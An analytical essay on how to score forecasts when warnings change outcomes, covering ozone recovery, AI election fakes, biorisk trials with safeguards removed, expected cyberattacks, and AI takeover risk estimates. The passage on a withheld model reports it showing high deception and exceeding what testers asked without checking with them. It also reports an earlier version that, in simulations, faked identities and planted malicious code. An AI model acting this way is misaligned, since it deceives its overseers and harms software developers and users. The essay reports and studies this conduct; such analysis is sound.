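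The episode shows that the response was less complete than official records suggested, though it has no bearing on whether chlorine destroys ozone. NOAA's 2022 assessment estimated that the unreported production would delay the recovery of polar ozone by up to three years.

### Checking the ozone

Reproducing the Antarctic ozone hole is a weak test of today's models, because scientists added the cloud reactions to models after discovering the hole. The Arctic spring of 2020 is a better test. An unusually cold and stable ring of polar winds led to record chemical ozone loss there, and models reproduced this loss when scientists gave them that year's weather.

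Elsewhere the evidence is mixed. In the upper stratosphere, mid-latitude ozone rose by 1.5% to 2.2% per decade between 2000 and 2020. This matched model simulations, although part of the rise comes from cooling caused by carbon dioxide. In the lower stratosphere, models simulate a small recovery in the mid-latitudes, but observations suggest a small decline. This is the clearest mismatch between the models and the measurements, though it may be noise because natural variation there is large. Total ozone across most of the world rose by 0.3% per decade from 1996 to 2020, with an uncertainty at least as large as the trend.

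Recent Antarctic ozone holes show that a single year's data can settle little. The UN's weather agency reported that the 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026). Its ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average maximum of 50.1 million tons in 1990–2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring and averaged 9.6 million square miles during the peak season (NOAA, 2026).

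Chlorine falls by less than 1% a year, too slowly to explain the difference. Scientists attribute the 2026 hole to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica. Paul Newman, who led the 2009 simulation, said the hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chemical levels of 2000. His estimate is also a counterfactual, but it is much safer than the simulation of 2065 because scientists have observed many Antarctic springs with chlorine at about the 2000 level.

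It is too early to score the date of full recovery. NOAA's 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 across most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. Newman had earlier given 2032 as the date for a return to that level, according to Live Science's *Climate Success Story*. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) states that the full 2026 assessment is due at the end of that year.

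The ozone layer could recover later than forecast even if the model's chemistry is right. Reimann (2026) found that about 3.6% of the ozone-depleting chemicals that factories make as raw material for other products escape into the air, whereas earlier projections assumed 0.5%. If leakage continues at that rate, recovery in the mid-latitudes could come seven years later. A scorer would need to rerun the model with actual emissions, as with the COVID-19 scenarios, before attributing a missed date to its chemistry.

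### How much depends on growth

No measurement can test the assumption that production would have grown by 3% a year. The table shows how this assumption affects total emissions after 1987, in multiples of 1987 emissions.

| Annual growth | Total emitted, 1988–2020 | Total emitted, 1988–2065 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33 | 78 |
| 1% | 39 | 118 |
| 2% | 47 | 188 |
| 3% | 57 | 310 |

Growth of 3% gives less than twice the total emissions of no growth by 2020, but four times as much by 2065. The simulated loss of 17% by 2020 is therefore much less sensitive to the assumed growth rate than the loss of 67% by 2065. The later figure also depends on the model being accurate at chlorine levels far above any observed.

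Growth of 3% a year was a plausible guess in 1987. CFC production had grown by about 10% a year before 1974, then fell as people gave up spray cans, and was rising again by the mid-1980s. Another 78 years of 3% growth is much harder to believe, because people would have had to keep buying more CFCs while ozone holes spread and sunburn became a serious hazard. NOAA's 2022 assessment calls growth of 3% to 3.5% an "extreme scenario". Young said that "we can hope that we never would have reached the catastrophic world" he had simulated, according to Advanced Science News' *Landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance against global warming*.

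His remark points to an ambiguity in the words "without the treaty". The simulations describe a world in which nobody ever restricts CFCs. But if governments had failed to agree in 1987, they would more likely have tried again after NASA released its Antarctic measurements. In that case, signing in 1987 prevented only the damage that a few more years of delay would have caused, which is smaller than the difference between the real and simulated worlds. Still, experts can underestimate political action as well as overestimate it. Richard Stolarski, one of Newman's co-authors, told NASA Earth Observatory that he hadn't expected the treaty to work as well as it did.

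A shorter simulation avoids most of this difficulty. In 2015 Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues also assumed 3% growth, but used the weather of recent years. They estimated that without the treaty the Antarctic hole would have been 40% larger by 2013, and that a deep ozone hole would have formed over the Arctic in the cold spring of 2011. These results assume only about 25 years of continued growth, and governments might plausibly have failed to act for that long.

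The forecast that continued emissions would do serious and lasting damage does not depend on emissions growing. Even at the emission rates of the late 1980s, CFCs would have kept accumulating for decades, and the chlorine already in the air was enough to open a hole over Antarctica every spring.

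## Scoring forecasts of AI misuse and accidents

Ozone scientists could simulate a world without the Montreal Protocol because they had measured the reactions that destroy ozone. Nobody has similar equations for what criminals would do with an unguarded AI system, or for what the system might do by accident, so the no-action forecast is again the hard one to score. A scorer can check an unconditional forecast of a blackout, an epidemic or a mass theft of bank data in the ordinary way. Unlike human extinction, these harms would leave survivors who could count the losses and trace the cause from records.

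### How a warning can change the outcome

A company that takes a warning seriously can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, restrict it to approved customers, or delay or cancel its release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, lists safeguards for each stage of a model's development and use, from sealed test environments during research to protection against misuse after public release. A government can also order a company to withhold a model. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that members of the US Congress have proposed banning superintelligence, pausing advanced AI development and requiring a kill switch.

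Forecasters have to specify which of the company's responses a no-action forecast leaves out. "If the company does nothing" could mean that the model answers every request but is open only to vetted researchers, or that it refuses dangerous requests but anyone can use it.

Companies also respond to harm that has already happened. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) cites two developments as signs of growing risk. One was a security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The other was early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own safety rules. Only the second is a forecast, so before calling it self-defeating, a scorer would have to separate its influence from the incident's.

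### The model OpenAI did not release

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what testers asked without checking with them.

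OpenAI evidently thought releasing the model would be too dangerous. No outcome can confirm or refute that judgement, because the public never used the model. OpenAI also gave no probability of any particular harm. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) expected some people to dismiss the cancellation as a way of exciting investors, and replied that investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. That is a reasonable point about OpenAI's motives, but it doesn't help estimate the danger.

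A scorer could look instead at GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version that OpenAI did release. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that in simulations the model created fake identities to deceive software developers and put malicious code into open-source projects. It made such unsanctioned attacks more often than previous OpenAI models did. If investigators find few real attacks of this kind despite wide use, the tests probably overstate the danger, but if they find many, the decision about GPT-6.1 looks better. The test results are hard to interpret, though, because the model often seemed to know it was in a simulation.

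The comparison has the same gap as the records of a hospital that treats every patient above a certain risk. If OpenAI never releases a model that scores worse than some limit on deception, nobody can learn from public use how much harm such models do. Later versions won't fill the gap, because OpenAI said it would build them on the same base model while correcting the failings that were the reason to expect harm.

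Cancelling a release also leaves some of the risk in place. Jackson notes that agents inside OpenAI had already targeted outside organisations. A forecast of harm "if OpenAI releases the model" should therefore exclude accidents during testing, which can happen whether or not the model is released.

### AI fakes and the 2024 elections

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024*, published in January 2024, ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. About three billion people were due to vote in that period, and the report warned that false content, which AI had made easier to produce, could undermine the legitimacy of the governments they elected. Later that month, New Hampshire voters received calls in which a fake voice of President Biden told them not to vote in the state's primary.

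Researchers later found far less disruption than such warnings suggested. The Alan Turing Institute counted 16 viral AI fakes or falsehoods in the British general election and 11 in the European and French elections combined, and found no evidence that they had changed a result. Meta said AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified during that year's major elections. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), found that half of their cases involved no intent to deceive, and that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

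The forecast could not be given a Brier score because the Forum had ranked risks without giving a probability or defining disruption. The definition matters in cases like Romania's, where in December 2024 the constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election. The ruling mentioned improper use of AI, but the case centred on a coordinated TikTok campaign and undeclared funding. It would therefore count towards a loose forecast that "AI disrupts an election" but not towards one about fakes.

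Preparation could explain some of the gap. Twenty technology companies signed an agreement in February 2024 to combat deceptive AI content in elections, and American regulators declared AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal the same month. OpenAI said ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of candidates in the month before the American election.

But people who met a refusal could download an open image generator or use Grok, the chatbot on X, which had few restrictions on pictures of politicians. If refusals had been preventing a large number of effective fakes, many of them should have been made with those tools instead. Simon, Altay and Mercier had also argued before the elections, in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), that the fears were overblown because false stories were already plentiful and demand limited their spread.

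Exaggeration therefore probably explains more of the gap than preparation does. The evidence is weaker for private messages, which researchers can't easily see, and for any general loss of trust. It also comes from elections held with the tools of 2024, so it is a poor guide to elections held with better tools.

### Biological risk, with and without safeguards

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful attempt to forecast AI harm with and without a response. LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The study surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists, most of them invited for their success in forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that chance would change under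 various conditions.

| Condition | Median expert's risk for 2028 | What could test the figure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | Whether such an epidemic happens |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | Whether such an epidemic happens, now that AI has passed the test |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% | Nothing, unless AI reaches that level without the safeguards below |
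| The same, with safeguards on models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% | Nothing, unless AI reaches that level with both safeguards in place |

The safeguards in the last row included protection against *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA would also have to check their customers and orders. The experts estimated that the two measures would remove most of the extra risk from AI.

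A single year can hardly distinguish these numbers. Suppose a scorer thinks the true annual risk is equally likely to be 0.3% or 1.5%. A year without an epidemic lowers the probability of the higher figure from 50% to 49.7%. The scorer would need about 250 such years in a row before the lower figure became 20 times as likely as the higher one. An epidemic in 2028 would raise the probability of the higher figure to 83%, but it would be unreasonable to wait for an epidemic in order to score the forecasts.

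The forecasts of AI's abilities were much easier to check, and they were badly wrong. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study. Precautions taken in response to the forecasts can't explain this error, because they don't make AI improve sooner.

Because the AI result came early, the forecasts can also be checked without waiting for an epidemic. Once AI had passed the test, anyone who stood by the 1.5% forecast should have adopted it as their actual estimate. Parry, Williams and colleagues later surveyed 77 people for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and the median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the question covered a slightly broader set of outbreaks. The two surveys had different mixes of respondents,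 and some people may have been counting on safeguards. Still, the gap suggests that forecasters may not believe their own conditional forecasts once the condition is met.

### A laboratory test without safeguards

Parry and colleagues asked about a trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. The novices had the necessary materials but few instructions. Active Site randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus several AI models, and removed the biological safeguards from some of these.

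| Novices completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

*Superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate forecasts, came closest here, though they also expected AI to help more than it did. The results imply that about five novices succeeded in one group and four in the other. The trial is strong evidence against a success rate of 27%, but with so few successes it can't rule out that AI doubled a low rate.

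The trial is a more direct test of a no-action forecast than anything available for Ebola, because Active Site could remove the safeguard without endangering anyone. But it tests only whether AI improves laboratory skill. Whether that skill leads to an epidemic also depends on how many people want to cause one, whether they can get dangerous materials, and how quickly health workers respond.

Respondents did treat the result as relevant. Of the 65 who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their forecast of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a repeat with newer models found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. They expected only 7% to succeed with AI in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030, and those forecasts could be scored directly against the results of other trials.

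Results from computer-based tests are more alarming. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI could enable people with little biology training to perform at or above expert level on such tasks. Forecasters underestimated AI on a written virology test but overestimated it in the laboratory. A scorer who used the written test as a proxy for danger would probably overstate how much mid-2025 models could help a novice.

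### The cyberattack expected by October 2027

On 9 October 2026 Curi reported that many AI industry insiders expected a "major event" in the next six to 12 months. Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were planning for the public reaction to one. They thought it would most likely be a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI said that its scenarios "are not treated as inevitable", and Anthropic declined to comment, so the forecast can be attributed only to the unnamed insiders.

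It reads as an unconditional forecast. An open letter that more than 100 companies had published in August was closer to a warning. *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the companies said organisations had only months to prepare. They asked governments to fund cyber defence, and AI companies to give defenders access to their best models during major attacks. The signatories set no deadlines and promised no money, which makes it hard to tell later whether anyone did what they asked.

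Sean Lawson, who has long criticised predictions of digital catastrophe, called the insiders' story a "failed script" that cyber policy had followed for thirty years. In *The Day After 2* (2026), he traced it to exercises such as one that the research organisation RAND published in 1996, in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. The United States was at war with Iran when he wrote, and he judged cyberattacks the least effective of Iran's responses up to then. Lawson accepted that planning is useful but objected that companies use frightening scenarios to influence Congress, and that journalists then treat important people's worry as evidence of the threat.

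His account of the record is right. Lawson and Valeriano (2020), in *The Russian ‘Cyber Pearl Harbor’ That Wasn’t*, found warnings of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" dating back to 1991. CSIS's *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe* concluded that there had never been a catastrophic cyberattack, and Chatham House's *Why cyber doomsday warnings do more harm than good* (2024) reached a similar conclusion about predictions of systemic collapse.

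If an event hasn't happened in n years, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of it happening next year at 1/(n + 2), which is about 3% after 30 years. Defenders of the old warnings can reply that security spending prevented the attacks, but they need independent evidence that it did. Iran is a useful case because it had a strong motive to attack, although its failure could be due to weak hackers or good defences.

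Laplace's rule treats every year as alike, but the insiders argue that AI has made the coming year different. Sabin reports that hackers once needed a long time to understand the machinery of a water system or power plant, and that AI is sharply reducing that time. An attack on American water systems had already used a script that AI had apparently written. These are good reasons to forecast above 3%, but they only show how easily attackers can get in, and a mass outage requires much more. A scorer shouldn't treat Lawson's thirty years as refuting the insiders, who still need better evidence than their own alarm.

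### A version that someone could score

The insiders gave no probability and didn't define a major event. The version below includes a probability and defines the event with thresholds that a forecaster could reasonably change.

| Part of the forecast | Wording |
|---|---|
| Period | 9 April to 9 October 2027 |
| Harm | A cyberattack cuts off electricity, running water, internet access or bank payments for at least one million people for at least 24 hours |
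| Role of AI | By 9 April 2028, a government agency publishes a finding that AI wrote code used to break in or carried out part of the intrusion |
| Response | By 9 April 2027, at least three leading AI companies have given their best defensive tools, free of charge, to at least 500 operators of American power, water or hospital systems |
| Probabilities | The chance of harm overall, with the response, and without it |

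The period is a literal reading of "six to 12 months". An attack before April would need a separate question, because the response might not yet be in place. The three probabilities also have to be consistent. For example, if the chance of an attack is 10% with the response and 25% without it, and the response has a 60% chance of happening, the overall chance of an attack is 16%.

The wording about AI matters because criminals now use AI for many minor tasks. Curi describes a hacker who allegedly used AI tools, including the Chinese model DeepSeek, to steal data from tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers, and then asked Anthropic's Claude Code where to sell it. The sales advice alone shouldn't make this an AI attack. The theft wouldn't count under the wording above anyway, because the reported harm was stolen data, not an outage.

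CSIS calls an event a catastrophe only if it causes casualties and destruction. A day without bank payments could therefore prove the insiders right without making CSIS's statement false. Forecasters who want to settle that disagreement need another question with a higher threshold, such as 100 deaths.

If the companies provide the tools, the scorer can score the 16% and 10% forecasts but not the 25% forecast. If the companies don't provide the tools and no attack follows, the insiders can't credit the tools with preventing one.

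### Stand-ins for a world without safeguards

Testing models with their safeguards removed lets researchers change one thing and hold the rest constant, as Active Site did in its trial. A security team can likewise let an unrestricted model attack a copy of a water plant's control system, much as Chrysler turned its clocks forward before 2000. Such tests can show that a model could help someone shut down a plant, but not how many people would try or whether staff would notice in time. The results also go out of date with each new model.

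Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come closer to real conditions because criminals use them. Users can also remove the developer's safeguards. But these models are usually weaker than the best closed ones, so their record may understate what a leading model would do without safeguards. Criminals can also switch between models, which can make safeguards look more effective than they are. Suppose 100 attackers would divide equally between an open model and a closed one if neither had safeguards. The closed model then starts to refuse, and 40 of its 50 attackers move to the open model. A scorer who sees 90 attacks with the open model and none with the closed one might credit the safeguards with preventing 90 attacks, when they prevented only ten.

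Organisations that are slow to adopt defences are the closest thing to a control group. If AI attacks are as dangerous as the August letter suggested, hospitals and water companies that ignored it should suffer more than those that acted. The slow ones may still benefit from other people's work, as unprepared countries did with Y2K, because software makers send them fixes and security companies disrupt the attackers. Their losses would then understate the danger. They may also attract criminals driven away from better-defended targets, which would make their losses overstate it. They also tend to be smaller and have older equipment, so a scorer can't assume that they differ from the others only in how they responded to the warning.

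A gradual rollout could remove that last problem. No AI company can train the staff of every water system at once, so some will have to wait. If the companies chose the order at random, a scorer could compare break-ins at systems that already had help with those at systems still waiting, without anyone withholding available protection. As with the Y2K comparisons, the result wouldn't show what would happen if every system went without help.

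## Judging forecasts of AI takeover or extinction

A scorer can compare water systems that have received help with those still waiting for it, because an attack on one leaves the others running. An AI takeover would affect everyone at once, leaving no separate groups to compare, and after human extinction nobody would be left to score the forecasts. If neither happens, forecasters can say that whatever precautions people took prevented it.

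Extinction also removes the reward for honesty. Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability p of extinction. Someone can calculate the Brier score later only if extinction hasn't happened, so the outcome is 0 and the score is p². A forecast of 0% therefore gets the best score, whatever the forecaster believes.

### What Christiano forecast

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and Donald Trump would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. If some survived, they could still score the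 forecast.

He gave more figures in the lecture and in an interview published a week later by Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*.

| Christiano's estimate of takeover risk | Period | Stated condition | What a scorer still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "High" | Three years | None | A probability |
| "Something like a coin flip" | Three years | AI development continues as fast as possible | What counts as slowing down |
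| Lower, but still "exceptionally high" | Three years | Governments brake hard | A probability, and which restrictions count |
| Nearer 10% than 1% | One year | None | A single figure |
| Significantly more than 10% | One year | Developers take no precautions that would slow them much | A probability, and which precautions count |

The one-year figure is best read as unconditional, because Christiano contrasted it with what would happen at full speed. He gave no unconditional figure for three years, and calculating one from the coin flip would also require the chance of government restrictions and the risk under them. With invented values of 40% for that chance and 20% for that risk, the overall risk would be 38%.

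Journalists altered the claims slightly. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, is more exact than Christiano's claim that the risk is nearer 10% than 1%, which would also be true of a 6% risk. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) still makes the forecast conditional, but on laboratories failing to take "proactive steps", which they could take without slowing down.

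Christiano named a response that a forecast could use as a condition. Constantin reports that Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough to prevent theft, which might take six to 12 months. A no-action forecast could give the risk if OpenAI and Anthropic don't both pause work on those algorithms for at least six months. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee. He said he was speaking as a private citizen, but he has more power than most forecasters to bring about the response that would make his forecast fail.

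### How much survival would tell

Suppose a scorer considers two views equally likely. On the grave view, the chance of catastrophe is 50% if nobody acts and 10% after strong action. On the rival view it is 1% either way. If people act strongly and survive, the probability of the grave view becomes

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.99) = 0.476

or about 48%. If people do nothing and survive, it falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.99), or about 34%. A weak response that cut the risk only to 40% would leave it at 38%.

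Waiting longer helps, but slowly. Suppose each figure covers three years and the risk is the same in every three-year period. After strong action, people would have to survive 31 periods, or 93 years, before the probability of the grave view fell below 5%. If nobody acted, five periods would be enough. Even these estimates are optimistic, because people who fear a takeover usually expect the danger to be concentrated around the arrival of very powerful AI, so quiet years before then provide little evidence against their view.

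The same arithmetic applies to Christiano's one-year figure. Suppose someone thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 10% or 1%. If all is well in November 2027, their confidence in the higher figure should fall only from 50% to 48%. That outcome would give almost no support to critics who say he was wrong or to supporters who say precautions saved the world. Three years of development at full speed without a takeover would be much stronger evidence against his coin-flip estimate, but people could get that evidence only by taking the risk.

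### What survivors can't report

*The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* (2025) describes two imaginary civilisations threatened by asteroids. One watches for asteroids and deflects them, while the other does nothing. People in both consider their policy a success, and those in the second never revise that judgment because the first asteroid to hit kills them all.

Suppose 1,000 civilisations neglect a danger that has a 50% chance of destroying each of them, and another 1,000 prepare and cut the chance to 10%. About 500 of the first group and 900 of the second survive. Someone who surveyed the survivors would find no catastrophes in either group and conclude that neglect works as well as preparation, because the survey would leave out the about 600 civilisations that were destroyed.

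Survival is some evidence that the danger was low, even though nobody would be alive to observe extinction. A patient who wakes up after an operation has some reason to think better of the surgeon, even though a dead patient would have learned nothing. People in 2026 can't be sure of being alive in 2029, so they will learn something if they are, and the calculation above still holds. The error is to compare only survivors and leave out the cases in which people died. Philosophers still disagree about how much to correct for this when inferring the size of a danger from humanity's long survival.

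The argument also does not show that any particular danger is real, because people who ignore an imaginary danger survive and report success too. The asteroid watchers have better evidence than their own survival, since they have seen the asteroids they deflected.

### A century of failed alarms

In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) compares warnings about AI with a century of earlier ones. He recalls that after the First World War a British prime minister expected the next war to wipe out European civilisation, and that after the Second, H. G. Wells thought the end of life was close and unavoidable. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, said the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war. Mueller finds today's alarmists "more cagey", since those who give AI a 10% chance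 of wiping out humanity within a decade can say they were "90 percent right" if that doesn't happen.

Morgenthau's forecast was wrong even if a response prevented the harm, because he had ruled out that any response would work. Mueller's examples are a good reason to distrust confident prophecy, but a weaker reason to distrust a forecast of 10%. If ten independent dangers each had a 10% chance of happening, there would be about a 35% chance that none of them would happen. Mueller also chose alarms that had failed, and nobody can calculate how often alarms are false without also counting those that proved justified.

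Observer selection doesn't help Mueller's opponents much, because a war that destroyed European civilisation would have left many people elsewhere to record it. They have a better reply in a line Mueller quotes with approval from a *New York Times* editorial: "Human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to." If the alarms led to restraint that helped prevent nuclear war, some of them may have been sound warnings that people heeded.

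### Probabilities without a track record

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to the numbers themselves. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, has put the chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years at 20% while calling such numbers "just gut feelings", according to *Are we creating alien beings?*

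These judgements vary widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views. Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. A reader commenting on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* cited a survey in which members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds rather than percentages. An employee of the institute replied that this probably affected the tournament's participants less.

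Someone who habitually exaggerates tiny risks could still have an excellent forecasting record, so a good record on other questions doesn't show who is right about AI takeover or extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. The two differ on only one event in a hundred, and that forecaster's Brier score is worse by an average of about 0.0000003 per forecast. It would take around a trillion forecasts to tell them apart.

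This is a strong argument against trusting anyone's choice between 1% and one in a million, but it doesn't apply to Christiano's forecast of roughly 50%. A forecaster who kept giving 50% to things that never happened would look bad after ten forecasts, although Christiano can't make ten independent forecasts of takeover.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject policies that restrict AI development, and add that such policies would probably increase the risk. One reader replied that if the risk is so uncertain, they can't be confident that restrictions would increase it either. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom, which is a reasonable political principle but isn't evidence that the risk is low.

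Another reader doubted that a no-action forecast for AI could mean anything. Climate scientists can describe a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions, but AI companies work on making their systems controllable because customers want products that do as they ask. This is a good objection to forecasting "the risk if nobody works on safety", but it applies less to a forecast that names one measure, such as the pause Christiano wants.

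### Whether anything could count against the forecast

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that the book lacks the evidence its title calls for. Optimists add that developers have made successive models safer by trial and error. The book's defenders reply that people will get only one attempt with the first system powerful enough to take over, so success with weaker systems proves little.

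The defenders may be right that good behaviour in weaker models doesn't count against the theory, but then bad behaviour in those models can't count in its favour. People who cite a model's scheming as a sign of danger have to accept that less scheming would be at least a weak sign of safety.

The charge of unfalsifiability applies more to forecasts of disaster with no date than to Christiano's forecast, which survival could at least weaken. Forecasters can answer the charge more fully by saying what they expect to see before the disaster. Suppose a warning sign has an 80% chance of appearing if the grave view is true and a 40% chance if the rival view is true. If the grave view starts at 50%, its probability rises to 67% if the sign appears and falls to 25% if it doesn't. Either result is much more informative than survival after strong action.

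### Capabilities and warning signs

Christiano told Patel that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development didn't slow. People could score that forecast in November 2027 if they had agreed on a definition of superintelligence. If it hasn't arrived by then, his estimate of how soon it will come will look a little worse, but nobody will have learned whether people could control it.

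Some forecasts of AI capabilities have already been scored. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers by 2025. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

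The more worried group therefore had a better sense of how fast AI would improve. That may not be a reason to trust their view of extinction more, since the institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk. This is only a rough test, because the questions also covered subjects such as hydrogen prices and carbon capture. A more basic problem is that the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 short-term indicators, so the outcomes can do little to show which side is right.

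Warning signs are useful only if forecasters list them in advance. Christiano said in Toronto that the previous three to six months had brought roughly what he would expect to see shortly before something very bad. He may well be right, but a scorer can't check how many other signs he would have expected that didn't appear. His claim to Patel is easier to test. He said that fixing *reward hacks*, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly, would help for the next few generations of models. Developers will find out whether it does, but they might train away the visible symptom and leave its cause in place, so fewer reward hacks would be only modest evidence of safety.

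Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest choosing early questions with a *conditional tree*. In their illustration, the first question is whether AI will score above 70% on a software-engineering test by 2030. The chance of world economic growth above 15% a year by 2045 is 45% if it does and 10% if it doesn't. The chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070 ranges from 1% to 20%, depending on the earlier answers. They contrast this with a tree that starts with whether the Red Sox will win the World Series, which doesn't change the later probabilities.

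They rate each question by its *evidence ratio*, which is roughly

(gap between the average forecasts on the two branches) / (average spread of forecasts within a branch)

If forecasters give catastrophe an average chance of 12% on one branch and 4% on the other, and the standard deviation on each branch is four points, the ratio is 2. A high ratio means that forecasters expect the answer to change their minds and bring them closer together. They may be wrong. In the biosecurity surveys discussed earlier, the median risk estimate didn't rise after AI achieved the result that forecasters had said would raise it. Public events can show whether the early branches come true, but the link from the last of them to catastrophe stays untested.

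### Forecasting the response

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock separate the chance that society adopts a measure from the effect the measure would have. They give the example of a carbon tax that would work but looks useless because forecasters expect governments to adopt it only after Florida is under water.

Forecasts of whether a preventive measure such as a pause will be adopted can be scored in the ordinary way. According to Constantin, Christiano thought a pause would be reasonably likely to happen if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it. A forecaster could instead give a probability that both companies will stop work on new training algorithms for at least six months, starting before November 2027.

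Such questions would also test for sleepwalk bias. In the invented example above, a 40% chance of government restrictions gave an overall three-year risk of 38%. If the true chance of restrictions were 80%, the overall risk would be 26% with the same conditional figures. Forecasters who repeatedly underestimate how often governments and companies act are therefore probably overestimating the overall risk. Their forecasts of the risk without action could still be right, and scoring their forecasts of the response doesn't show whether the response reduced the danger.

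### Predicting other forecasters

When no event can settle a question, organisers can score forecasters on how well they predict each other. In the best-known version, from *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), the organiser divides people with good forecasting records into two separate teams and pays each person more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects the others to aim for the truth, the natural way to match them is to give the most accurate answer.

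But it isn't the only one. In an example from Karger, Monrad and colleagues, three people forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize if they agree. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. If they all know that one of them will always do the careful modelling, and expect careful modelling to lead to the same answer, only 500 million remains stable.

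In a test of the method, 1,284 people forecast things such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather a few weeks ahead. One group was told it would be scored against the real outcomes, another against superforecasters' answers, and a third that it would not be scored. The median standardised error (lower is better) was −0.53 for the first group, −0.52 for the second and −0.34 for the third. Scoring against real outcomes did somewhat better on a measure that used each person's full range of estimates.

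This is good evidence that people work harder when someone scores them, even against other people's opinions, but it is weaker evidence about forecasts of extinction. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that the participants were predicting a separately recruited panel of skilled forecasters, not another team scored in the same way. That panel was competing for a prize for accuracy against real outcomes, an incentive no panel can have when forecasting extinction.

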